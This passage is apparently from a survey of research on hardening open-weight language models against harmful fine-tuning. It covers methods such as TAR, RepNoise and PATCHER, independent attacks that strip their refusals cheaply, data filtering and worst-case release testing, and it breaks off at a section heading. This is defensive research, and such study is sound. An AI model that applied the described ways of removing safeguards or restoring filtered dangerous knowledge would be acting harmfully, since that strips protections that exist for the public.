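*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen hardening methods and reduces them to four formulas. Each builds on an ordinary safety-training loss, $L_{\text{align}}$, which is low when the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones well. Training lowers the total loss, so anything the developer adds to $L_{\text{align}}$ becomes another training goal.

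One group of methods protects a neighbourhood of the released weights. If $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\delta$ for a displacement, the loss is

$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta)+\lambda L_c(\theta),$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of displacements the developer prepares for, $L_c$ is the loss on ordinary tasks and $\lambda$ is the weight on that loss. The developer looks for the displacement in $\Delta$ that does the most damage and trains the model to behave well even there. Vaccine disturbs the model's internal activations in this way. VAA disturbs the weights, and gives extra practice on the examples whose safe answers the model forgets most easily. LoX skips the training and simply extends the change that safety training made to the weights, which should move the model into a flatter region.

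Zloczower and colleagues call the protected region a basin, although a model moved within it only resists losing its refusals and does not return to its original weights. The region is also limited in size. If the developer prepares for displacements up to length 1, and each attack step moves the weights by 0.01 in the same direction, the attacker moves them out of the region after 100 steps.

Other methods go after the harmful information itself, with the loss

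$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta)-\beta L_h(\theta)+\alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta).$$

$L_h$ is low when the model readily gives harmful answers, and the minus sign means that training raises it. $R_{\text{purge}}$ removes useful structure from the activations that harmful requests produce. RepNoise, for example, pushes these activations towards random noise, so that an attacker's training has little to build on. Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading methods for removing dangerous knowledge. This suggests that the methods mostly hide the knowledge, since training on unrelated material could not bring it back if it had been erased.

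Look-ahead methods simulate the attacker:

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda R(\theta'),\qquad \theta'=\text{SimAttack}(\theta;D_h).$$

Here $D_h$ is a set of harmful examples, $\theta'$ denotes the weights after a practice attack, and $R$ is a penalty, chosen by the developer, on how the attacked model behaves. Booster simulates one training step and penalises the progress that step makes towards harmful answers. CTRAP also simulates one step, but penalises the attacked model for still being useful, by training it to produce a fixed error word in ordinary conversation.

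The remaining methods don't simulate an attacker. They add a term $L_{\text{couple}}(\theta;D_h,D_c)$ that ties improvement on the harmful examples, $D_h$, to worse performance on a set of ordinary ones, $D_c$. SEAM does this by adjusting the weights until the change that best improves harmful answers also makes ordinary answers worse. SDD does it with data, teaching the model to respond to harmful requests with fluent answers about something else. For example, it might answer a question about explosives with a competent paragraph on gardening. If the method works, an attacker who trains that habit away will also damage the model's general ability to follow instructions.

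Zloczower and colleagues use the term self-destruction for methods like CTRAP, SEAM and SDD, which aim to leave the attacker with a useless model. The term goes back to *Self-Destructing Models*, a 2023 paper by Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues. Despite the title, the paper's method, MLAC, mainly tries to keep the harmful task hard to learn, and the survey classifies it that way. Self-destruction might also help users who remove a model's refusals by accident, since they may overlook the lost refusals but will notice that the model can no longer write.

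All four formulas require the developer to assume a particular attacker in advance, by fixing a maximum displacement, a set of harmful examples or a number of simulated steps. A real attacker decides how long to train after getting the released weights. Zloczower and colleagues argue that enough training will take a model past whatever the developer prepared for, since nothing enforces the protection after release. Experiments are needed to measure how much training that takes.

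### TAR, step by step

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a look-ahead method called TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. Several other teams have since attacked it, so it is a good one to follow in detail. TAR looks for weights that minimise

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

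The first term is the average safety loss after a simulated attack. The second measures damage to ordinary abilities by adding the usual prediction loss on harmless text to the squared distance between the model's activations on that text and the activations it had before this stage of training. The two $\lambda$s set the balance between the terms.

Training goes as follows:

1. The developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as standard refusal training.
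2. The program copies the current weights and attacks the copy with 64 steps of fine-tuning on harmful data.
3. It measures the safety loss of the attacked copy and works out which change to the copy's weights would reduce it.
4. It applies that change to the original weights, together with a change that protects ordinary abilities, and discards the copy.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, with new simulated attacks each time. Tamirisa and colleagues used 100 rounds for refusals and 750 for dangerous knowledge.

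Calculating exactly how a change in the starting weights alters the end point of 64 training steps would take a great deal of computation, so in step 4 TAR assumes that the attack shifts the weights by the same amount even after their starting values change. Suppose one weight starts at 2.0 and the attack moves it to 1.4. If a value slightly above 1.4 would make the attacked copy safer, TAR raises the starting weight to, say, 2.1, assuming the same attack would now end at 1.5.

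The choice of safety loss mattered a great deal. Henderson and colleagues had tried to maximize the attacker's loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues did the same, training produced a model whose loss rose during the first few steps of the simulated attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. For dangerous knowledge, they instead rewarded maximum uncertainty about the next word, and this defense eventually lasted through all 64 simulated steps. For refusals, they used a standard preference-training loss.

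They then ran 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long, on a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct hardened with TAR to withhold knowledge of dangerous biology. On a multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25%, the undefended model scored 70.5%. After the attacks, models with earlier safeguards averaged between 61% and 66%, and the TAR model averaged 35.2%. However, four of the 26 attacks clearly succeeded, raising the TAR model's score to at least 60%, and in one case to 68%. Hardening lowered the model's score on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%.

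The gain on refusals was much smaller. The average success rate across five attacks was 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model and 63.9% for the TAR version (61.7% according to the paper's text). TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. TAR's reputation therefore comes mainly from restricting knowledge, which is a different task from preserving refusals.

Later tests contradicted even that result. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated three of the original attacks on the biology model five times each, changing only the random seed. The TAR team had reported two of these attacks as complete failures and one as a partial success. In the new runs, the best attempt at each passed 60%. Qi and colleagues traced much of TAR's apparent protection to an instability in the first few training steps,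 where the attacker's updates became so large that they probably broke the model. Attacks that avoided the instability succeeded consistently. An early version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but the published version claims resistance to hundreds.

Attacks on RepNoise had similar results. With the examples in a random order, the best attacks at two of the three learning rates made the hardened model almost as harmful as an undefended one. Fine-tuning on 100 selected examples with no harmful content also largely restored its harmful answers. Training the TAR model on biology text that it was never meant to forget brought back most of its dangerous knowledge. Both methods had apparently made the information harder to reach without removing it.

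### Simulating a longer attack

If 64 simulated steps are too few, a developer can simulate more. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents PATCHER, a look-ahead method that simulates 300 steps. To save computing time, it reuses the resulting displacement for 1,000 steps of safety training. PATCHER takes a little over twice as long as plain safety training.

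The paper's theory explains why a longer simulation should help, and also where the help runs out. Let $\sigma$ be the relative error in the direction of each safety update, compared with the direction that would best counter the real attack. Suppose the real attack lasts $T_{\text{test}}$ steps and the simulated one is $d$ steps shorter. For a small learning rate $\eta$, and leaving out terms of order $\eta^2$,

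$$\sigma\lesssim\eta M_-\,T_{\text{test}}+\eta\,G M_+\,d.$$

$M_-$ and $M_+$ limit how fast the slopes of the harmful and safe losses change, and $G$ limits the ratio between those slopes. The first term comes from treating the attack as a fixed displacement, a shortcut also used in TAR, and it grows with the length of the real attack, however long the simulated one is. The second term comes from simulating too short an attack, and it vanishes when the simulated attack is as long as the real one. The bound therefore gives the developer less assurance the longer the attacker trains, although an upper bound cannot prove that the defence fails. The derivation assumes that the developer simulates the attack with the attacker's own data.

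That assumption matters in practice. The experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, and attacks whose data mixed harmful examples with harmless mathematics problems. The table gives the attack success rate afterwards on one set of harmful requests:

| Source of the attacker's harmful examples | Plain safety training | PATCHER | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the simulated attacks | 56.0% | 18.2% | 91.2% |
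| A second collection | 70.4% | 37.1% | 92.1% |
| A third collection | 76.1% | 71.4% | 97.0% |

PATCHER worked well when the developer had guessed the attacker's data correctly, but it barely helped when the guess was furthest off. Its protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew. Simulating 300 steps worked much better than simulating 50, but the benefit levelled off beyond that. The hardened model learned the mathematics about as well as an unhardened one, so PATCHER still allows legitimate fine-tuning, unlike the lock described earlier, which blocks all training. TAR did worse than plain safety training in every case. The team that proposed PATCHER ran these comparisons, so rival methods may have done badly partly because nobody tuned them for these tests.

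### What happens when the attacker keeps training

Another kind of test runs a simple attack for a long time. In research on defences against adversarial inputs, which are requests or images designed to mislead a model, standard advice is to check whether doubling the attacker's effort brings more success, because most real attackers who can make 100 attempts can also make 1,000. Zloczower and colleagues applied the same reasoning to fine-tuning. They hardened four chat models, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B, with six methods each: Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and a version of an unlearning method. They attacked every hardened model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs, and ran the same attacks on the unhardened models.

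Each run trained the model for three passes over 9,000 harmful examples. At 21 points during training, the team gave the model 1,000 new harmful requests and scored its answers with StrongREJECT, an automated grader that rates from 0 to 1 how useful an answer is to the person asking. They also measured capability with 600 ordinary test questions. Each run therefore has two curves, one for StrongREJECT scores and one for capability, which show more than a single summary number such as the tamper resistance integral.

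In all 72 runs, the hardened model was more harmful at the end than at release. Its StrongREJECT score rose by 0.372 on average, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. Even a very small increase puts a model above its starting level, so the comparison with unhardened models is stronger evidence against the hardening. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six hardened versions ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unhardened model ended at 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness also climbed during the first pass through the data, over about the same stretch of training as in the unhardened model, so the hardening often did little to delay the increase.

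The capability scores complicate this, as four of the runs at the highest learning rate show:

| Method and model | Harmfulness after the attack | Capability before | Capability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | below 0.07 throughout | 0.425 | 0.378 |

The attack on Vaccine produced a model that was more harmful and more capable than the one the developer released. CTRAP is meant to make a successful attack ruin the model, but Zephyr trained with CTRAP became very harmful and lost only about an eighth of its capability score. The attack on Qwen3 trained with VAA left a model that did little better than guessing on the test questions. A developer could reasonably count that run as a success for the defense, even though it is one of the 72 in which harmfulness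 rose.

VAA on Zephyr is the one clear exception, because its harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any learning rate. But hardening had already cut the capability score of the model the developer would release by more than a third, to 0.425 from the ordinary Zephyr's 0.664. VAA also failed on Llama-3.1, as did the other five methods, so the exception seems specific to the combination of VAA and Zephyr.

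Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack with one random seed, one dataset and one objective, so the attacker never adapted to the defence. A determined opponent would probably do better. However, they also ported the unlearning method to a task it was not designed for, and some defences might have been stronger in a different setup. They tested none of the methods that try to remove harmful information, although the earlier experiments on RepNoise give little reason for optimism about them. Nobody knows whether VAA on Zephyr would withstand an attack longer than three passes through the data.

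### The worst case across 21 models

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) varied the type of attack instead of its length. They tested 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. Five of the models were hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct published by the inventors of the hardening methods, so poor reimplementation cannot explain these models' failures. For each model and attack, the team tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by no more than 10%.

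The capability limit keeps the search realistic. Without it, the version of Qwen3-8B that looked most harmful under one attack scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%, and would have been of little use to anyone planning something dangerous.

All 21 models had at least one serious weakness, with worst StrongREJECT scores above 0.74. For ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the worst scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. These figures are not comparable with the lower ones from Zloczower and colleagues, who used a different version of the grader and different requests. In a smaller trial, bigger models were no safer. Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 under an attack for which Qwen3-8B scored 0.81, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

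Ordinary post-training had no consistent effect on how harmful models were after an attack. In the Qwen3 family, the finished chat models ended up slightly less harmful than the raw pre-trained ones. Qwen3-4B, for instance, averaged 0.76 across the malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for its raw version. In the Llama family, the finished models ended up more harmful, apparently because they gave better answers once they had stopped refusing. Making a model more helpful can therefore make it more dangerous once its refusals are removed, even if the training didn't weaken those refusals.

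Among the five published hardened models, only TAR lowered the worst score noticeably, by 0.12 from the ordinary model's 0.88. But TAR also made the model much less capable. Before any attack, it scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, while the ordinary Llama scored about 45%. Part of the loss came from ignoring the required answer format, but a more lenient grader raised its score only to 24%. Because StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers, some of TAR's apparent safety may come from being worse at answering any question.

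Hossain and colleagues then applied seven hardening methods themselves to three models. With Booster, SDD and two other methods, average harmfulness ended within 0.04 of the unhardened model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR reduced the average on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 but did not reduce it on the other two models. Two methods lowered the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 10% and still left average harmfulness at 0.70 or higher. Both methods used the settings from their original papers, and better settings might have limited the damage.

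*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that safeguards in models hardened against fine-tuning can also fail without any fine-tuning.

### How many steps, and at what price

Across the field, inventors of hardening methods tend to report more resistance than others find. According to Casper and colleagues, papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while independent testers have confirmed resistance to at most several hundred training steps. Because steps and examples are different units, the gap may be narrower than it sounds. At 32 examples a step, 300 steps use 9,600 examples. But the protection still disappeared in the reruns of TAR, which were like-for-like comparisons.

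The cost of an attack matters more than the number of training steps it takes. Some models trained on filtered data withstand thousands of steps, but Casper and colleagues point out that even such an attack might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable harmful examples could be a bigger obstacle, but nobody has shown that it is. Qi and colleagues suggest borrowing from the certification of safes, where a TL-15 rating means that a safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A similar rating would also describe open-weight models accurately, though at present it might show that an attack costs only tens of dollars.

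Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. Tse and colleagues advise developers to allow for more uncertainty in their risk estimates for open models, partly because durability tests have misled people before. That advice seems right, and the tests have mostly erred by overstating durability.

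The kinds of hardening tested so far make it slightly harder, at best, to deliberately remove a model's refusals. The added difficulty matters even less when one person can do the work and upload the modified model for everyone else.

### Milder tampering

Hardening works better when the tampering is mild. Hossain and colleagues ran a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and harmful material in only 2% of the data. They adjusted the settings of two hardening methods to counter it, then searched again for attack settings that would break the hardened models. With adjusted settings, Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but lowered Llama-3-8B's only from 0.56 to 0.41. A version of TAR lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 0.39 to 0.22. Under the full-strength attack, all the hardened models scored at least 0.82.

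The weak attack resembles a plausible accident. A company might train a customer-service model on old chat logs and overlook a few exchanges in which an employee gave advice that the model should refuse to give. Hardening could then preserve most of the refusals even if nobody at the company knew they were at risk, whereas repair requires someone to notice the damage first.

Many accidents involve no harmful examples, however, and there is less evidence about those. In the same study, fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmless data raised its average harmfulness to 0.35, while a version hardened with CRL, which trains the model to separate harmful from harmless requests in its internal activations, reached 0.26. Both figures come from the most damaging settings the team could find within the capability limit, so they are probably higher than a typical user would see. CRL gave almost no protection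 against malicious attacks, so a method that fails against attackers can still help somewhat against accidents. Conversely, RepNoise was designed to withstand harmful data but failed after fine-tuning on those 100 harmless examples.

Qi and colleagues separate safety from security much as Rosati and colleagues do, and they argue that a defence that helps only against accidents is still progress if its inventors state that limit. But the benefit has to justify the drawbacks for everyone who uses the model. Even with adjusted settings, Booster lowered the MMLU-Pro score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.08, from about 0.45, and that loss would also affect people who never fine-tune the model. Hardening might also make the model harder to repair later. A developer who hardens a model mainly against accidents should therefore test it on the ordinary datasets that its users are likely to train on, which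 most of these experiments did not do.

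## Experiments on models that never learned the dangerous material

Hardened models lose their refusals easily partly because the dangerous knowledge they refuse to share is still in the weights. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that an attacker has to teach the model the subject before it can help. Filtering has withstood more fine-tuning than safeguards added after pre-training, but undoing it still takes little compute for anyone who has the right data. Some developers also assume that someone will remove every safeguard, so they measure how dangerous the model would then be before deciding whether to release it.

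### Refusing to answer and not knowing the answer

Suppose two models decline to explain how to make a certain virus spread more easily. One was pre-trained on many papers about the subject and later trained to refuse such questions, while the other was never trained on the papers. An attacker can unlock the first by training it to comply with harmful requests in general. The training examples needn't mention viruses, because the model can answer using what it learned in pre-training. With the second model, the attacker has to supply the facts, and examples about one virus may teach it little about another.

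Unlearning tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model after pre-training, but the attacks on RepNoise suggested that it often only hides that knowledge. Filtering the pre-training data should avoid this weakness, as long as the filter catches most of the relevant text.

### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They wanted the models to lack "biothreat proxy knowledge", meaning facts that are fairly harmless themselves but close to what a weapon-maker would need, such as facts about the genetic engineering of viruses.

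Their filter had two stages. A language model first extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on these subjects. Any training document with at least two of the terms then went to a small classifier, which used the whole text to determine whether the document was about the unwanted subject. About nine in ten documents had too few of the terms to need the classifier, so running it took less than 1% of the computing used for training. Ji and colleagues had thought cleaning the pre-training data would take too many resources, but it seems practical for one narrow subject.

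For most of pre-training, the filters for the two main filtered models removed every document that the word list flagged, 8.42% of the total, without using the classifier. The final stage used 50 billion tokens and contained more scientific and instructional text. In that stage, the "strong" filter again removed every flagged document, 9.36% of the total, while the "weak" filter used the classifier and removed 4.96%. Both filters therefore removed a good deal of harmless biology.

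The models' knowledge was also hard to measure. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge, when random guessing should score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues kept 868 questions that three other models could not guess from the options alone. They used a second format, with 1,076 questions, in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format.

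The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology. However, the team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the biology test, and none of the models could compete with good models of the same size. Filtering might harm a stronger model in ways that these tests would not detect.

For comparison, the team applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, with and without latent adversarial training. Circuit breaking trains adapters to scramble the activations that dangerous text produces. The team left out TAR because it took a lot of compute and had done badly in other people's tests. They gave the models no chat training, so the experiment doesn't directly test ordinary refusals. Before any fine-tuning, filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well, though circuit breaking did better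 on multiple-choice questions and filtering did better in the second format.

The first attack fine-tuned the models on two passes through the collection of biology documents, or about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as the models with circuit breaking. A second attack used only harmless text from Wikipedia. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology did not change, because ordinary fine-tuning data doesn't contain the missing facts. No hardening method has done as well against accidental damage. The protection applies only to the filtered subject, though, and the model's refusals on other subjects can still erode.

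Filtering failed when the prompt contained the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract of a particular biology paper. Given the abstract, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with relevant text in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the paper can also read it without the model's help. This argument is good for a single abstract, but weaker for a model that can search the web, read hundreds of papers and combine them.

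The researchers also tried mixing false information about dangerous biology into the final stage of training. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps because the fake documents taught them to recognise the subject's vocabulary.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run of ten thousand steps takes about ten hours on a single H200, a data-centre chip, and costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues accept that the computing is cheap but argue that data could be the main obstacle. The dataset they used, together with its related datasets and tests, cost over $200,000 to make, and they suggest that collecting good fine-tuning data might cost an attacker tens of thousands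 of dollars. However, the $200,000 figure includes the work of writing test questions, whereas the fine-tuning documents were mostly scientific text that an attacker could simply gather, though truly dangerous instructions may be much harder to find.

For some models, the filtered data is already public. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models, which learn to predict the amino acid sequences of proteins. The models had 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and their training data excluded viral proteins. The developers of two well-known open biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, have used this safeguard in some form. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but left them about as good on others. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47 to $79.

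Increasing model size 20-fold, from 150 million to 3 billion parameters, multiplied the computing needed for recovery by roughly 50. Maiwald and colleagues think this growth could become a serious obstacle for much larger models, but they trained each model only once, and an attacker able to run a much larger model probably has a larger budget too.

Their results also support the idea that an attacker has to supply the facts. When they removed only some families of viruses, the model got worse mainly at those families. Controlling access to data on the most dangerous viruses might therefore protect against a model's misuse even after its release. However, fine-tuning a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63% of its original deficit in accuracy at predicting the effects of viral mutations. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*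 similarly describes fine-tuning and probing, which reads information from a model's internal activations, as ways around these filters.

### Filtering more finely, and training against the subject

A filter that drops whole documents misses dangerous sentences in mostly harmless documents and removes harmless sentences along with dangerous ones. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give the example of GPT-2, an early language model that learned some French from phrases quoted in English web pages. They filtered individual tokens instead, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the neighbouring subject to preserve. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

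At the largest size, the model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size. When fine-tuned on medical papers, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens to catch up with the unfiltered model as a model treated with RMU did. RMU is an unlearning method that pushes the activations for a subject towards a random direction. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model, a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found over circuit breaking.

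Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. They removed the 20% of text with the most medical content. Then, once every 50 steps of pre-training, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, making that text less probable. For models with about 1 billion parameters, the table shows how much fine-tuning on medical papers brought each model level with an unfiltered one:

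| Safeguard | Tokens of fine-tuning needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million |

With suppression, the attack needed 2.09 million tokens of text, 20 times as many as with document filtering alone, up from 3 times as many in the smallest model. Suppression did little harm to general text prediction. Still, 2.09 million tokens is only about as much text as 20 novels.

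These numbers are hard to reconcile with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. Even relative to the amount of pre-training text, the attack in that paper was about 100 times as long as the one that undid Glarou and Jaggi's document filter. The results probably differ partly because the two papers measured recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered when it predicted medical papers as well as the unfiltered model did, and some of its improvement may come from learning how medical papers are written. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions. Until somebody applies both measures to the same model, "resists 10,000 steps" should count as a result for only one subject, one test and one model size.

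Other researchers let the model learn the material but confine it to parameters that the developer can remove. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports that its version of this method closely matches filtering in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and does far better than filtering when only some of the dangerous documents are labeled. A company could publish the weights without the removable part and keep the complete model for approved users. The developer still has to decide which related topics count as part of the dangerous subject. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which tests a related method on Wikipedia, compares it with a weak filter that removes only biology and a strict one that also removes medicine, chemistry and the environment.

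Evidence from models of frontier size is scarce. OpenAI filtered the pre-training data of gpt-oss for hazardous biology and also cut several biology datasets by about half. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared the 120-billion-parameter version with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. With refusals trained away, the two scored about equally on biology. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that the success of filtering depends on the details of how developers do it. That seems right, since halving the amount of text on a subject still leaves a large model plenty to learn from.

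### Which dangers a filter can reach

Filtering works best on technical knowledge that appears in a small share of documents and a model could not work out for itself. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish this knowledge from propensities, such as a tendency to write abusive text or comply with harmful requests. They attacked models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic content, and found that these were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than models trained on unfiltered data. A model needs only ordinary vocabulary to insult someone, and it may need to have seen abuse to recognise and refuse it.

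Casper and colleagues similarly think that filtering out a whole field of science or engineering can produce durable safeguards, but that filtering for propensities, or for very specialised topics within a science, does not. The same reasoning suggests that filters can do little about fraud and persuasion. A model that can write a convincing letter from a bank can also write a fraudulent one, and a developer could not remove that skill without removing business letters, advertising and political speeches from the training data.

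Computer security is harder to classify, because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge. When Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking exercises, its results on professional-level exercises barely improved. Most of its failures were general, such as running out of time, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach. Developers are trying to fix these weaknesses in every model, so filtering out hacking manuals would leave in place the general skills that hacking most depends on. Eight months later, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Anthropic reported that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance.

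A filtered model may still need to refuse some questions, if only to avoid inventing medical or chemical advice. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others, the results depended on the type of filter. The model trained without medical tokens refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and rarely refused anything else. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

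### Assuming that the safeguards will fail

For the release of gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI instead assumed that attackers would remove the model's refusals, and asked whether the result would be acceptable. This policy requires a good estimate of the worst an attacker could do, but neither resistance to modification nor recovery from it.

Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker with machine-learning expertise, access to specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They simulated this attacker using reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Rewarding compliance with dangerous requests cut refusals to nearly zero without harming the model's general abilities.

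They next tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and computer security. For biology, they trained it to search the web while answering questions, to learn from expert datasets, and to find errors that another model had inserted into laboratory protocols. For computer security, they trained it on the hacking exercises, with a terminal and a web browser.

They compared the results with those of three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and of OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful extra help towards creating a known biological threat. For the biology comparison, they used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, to represent what someone might get by evading its safeguards.

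On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on questions about practical, unwritten laboratory knowledge and lower on the rest. For this kind of question, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) instead cites a result 1.2 points below OpenAI's closed model. Either way, the gap is very small. In four further tests by the non-profit SecureBio, gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. However, gpt-oss was worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It also scored below o3 on computer security, and in simulated networks every model scored zero unless it received hints.

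Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available from open models but would not advance them substantially. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The comparison with other open models was cautious in that the team did not give those models the same harmful training, so they probably understated what attackers could already get from them. But their estimate of the absolute danger could be too low, as they acknowledge. Their datasets were small, their tools were basic, and they did not try further pre-training on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The security results are also outdated, as later findings with Claude Mythos Preview show.

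### A baseline that moves

Much of the argument for releasing gpt-oss concerns marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what people can already do. Tse and colleagues argue that a model adds very little risk if it only repeats capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. Withholding such a model would disadvantage legitimate users and barely hinder an attacker.

But each release can raise the baseline for judging the next one. Suppose the best open model scores 50% on a biology test where experts score 80%, and developers treat a 3-point improvement as marginal. After ten such releases, open models match the experts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up in this way. Wallace and colleagues make the same point about their own method and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

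The best reply to the objection is to set an absolute limit. OpenAI partly did this by comparing gpt-oss with o3, which it had judged against a fixed description of danger. Comparing an open model with the strongest current closed model would not set such a limit, because that standard rises as closed models improve. An open model with equal abilities may also carry more risk, because companies can surround a closed model with filters and monitoring.

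Two developers adopted versions of this policy in 2026. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran a worst-case fine-tuning study on its open models Inkling and Inkling-Small, as well as internal tests and tests by four outside organisations. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It calls such a finding "important but not sufficient", and also considered whether the model's ease of use, customisation, or handling of images and sound could make existing harmful capabilities easier to exploit.

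The Chinese developer DeepSeek adopted a policy in December 2026 that combines both standards. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company assigns each model one of three tiers for each of four risks, which are cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek can release a model that is less capable than the strongest existing open model. A model that matches or exceeds the strongest open model needs further analysis, mitigation and approval. If a model reaches the top tier, meaning its capabilities are at the global frontier, DeepSeek cannot publish the weights without documented evidence that the model is safely below the company's red lines.

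The objection about moving baselines doesn't apply to the top tier if its red lines stay fixed, but it still applies to the bottom tier, because any competitor's release can raise the level below which DeepSeek may publish freely. DeepSeek also requires tests without its online service's safeguards. These tests show what a user gets by running the model alone, but they are less demanding than training the model to do harm.

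A worst-case study also covers only the methods available when developers run it. Better fine-tuning techniques or better tools to connect to the model can make the same weights more dangerous a year later. Tse and colleagues point out that a comparison at release cannot determine how much harm later modifications might enable, and they propose explicit triggers for further evaluation.

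## Repair experiments after accidental damage

Filtering doesn't protect a model's refusals on subjects it doesn't cover, so someone who adapts a released model to ordinary work can still accidentally weaken them. Restoring them can take very little data, only ten examples in one set of experiments. But most researchers tested their repaired models only once, immediately after the repair, and some who tested further found that part of the damage remained.

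### Ten examples

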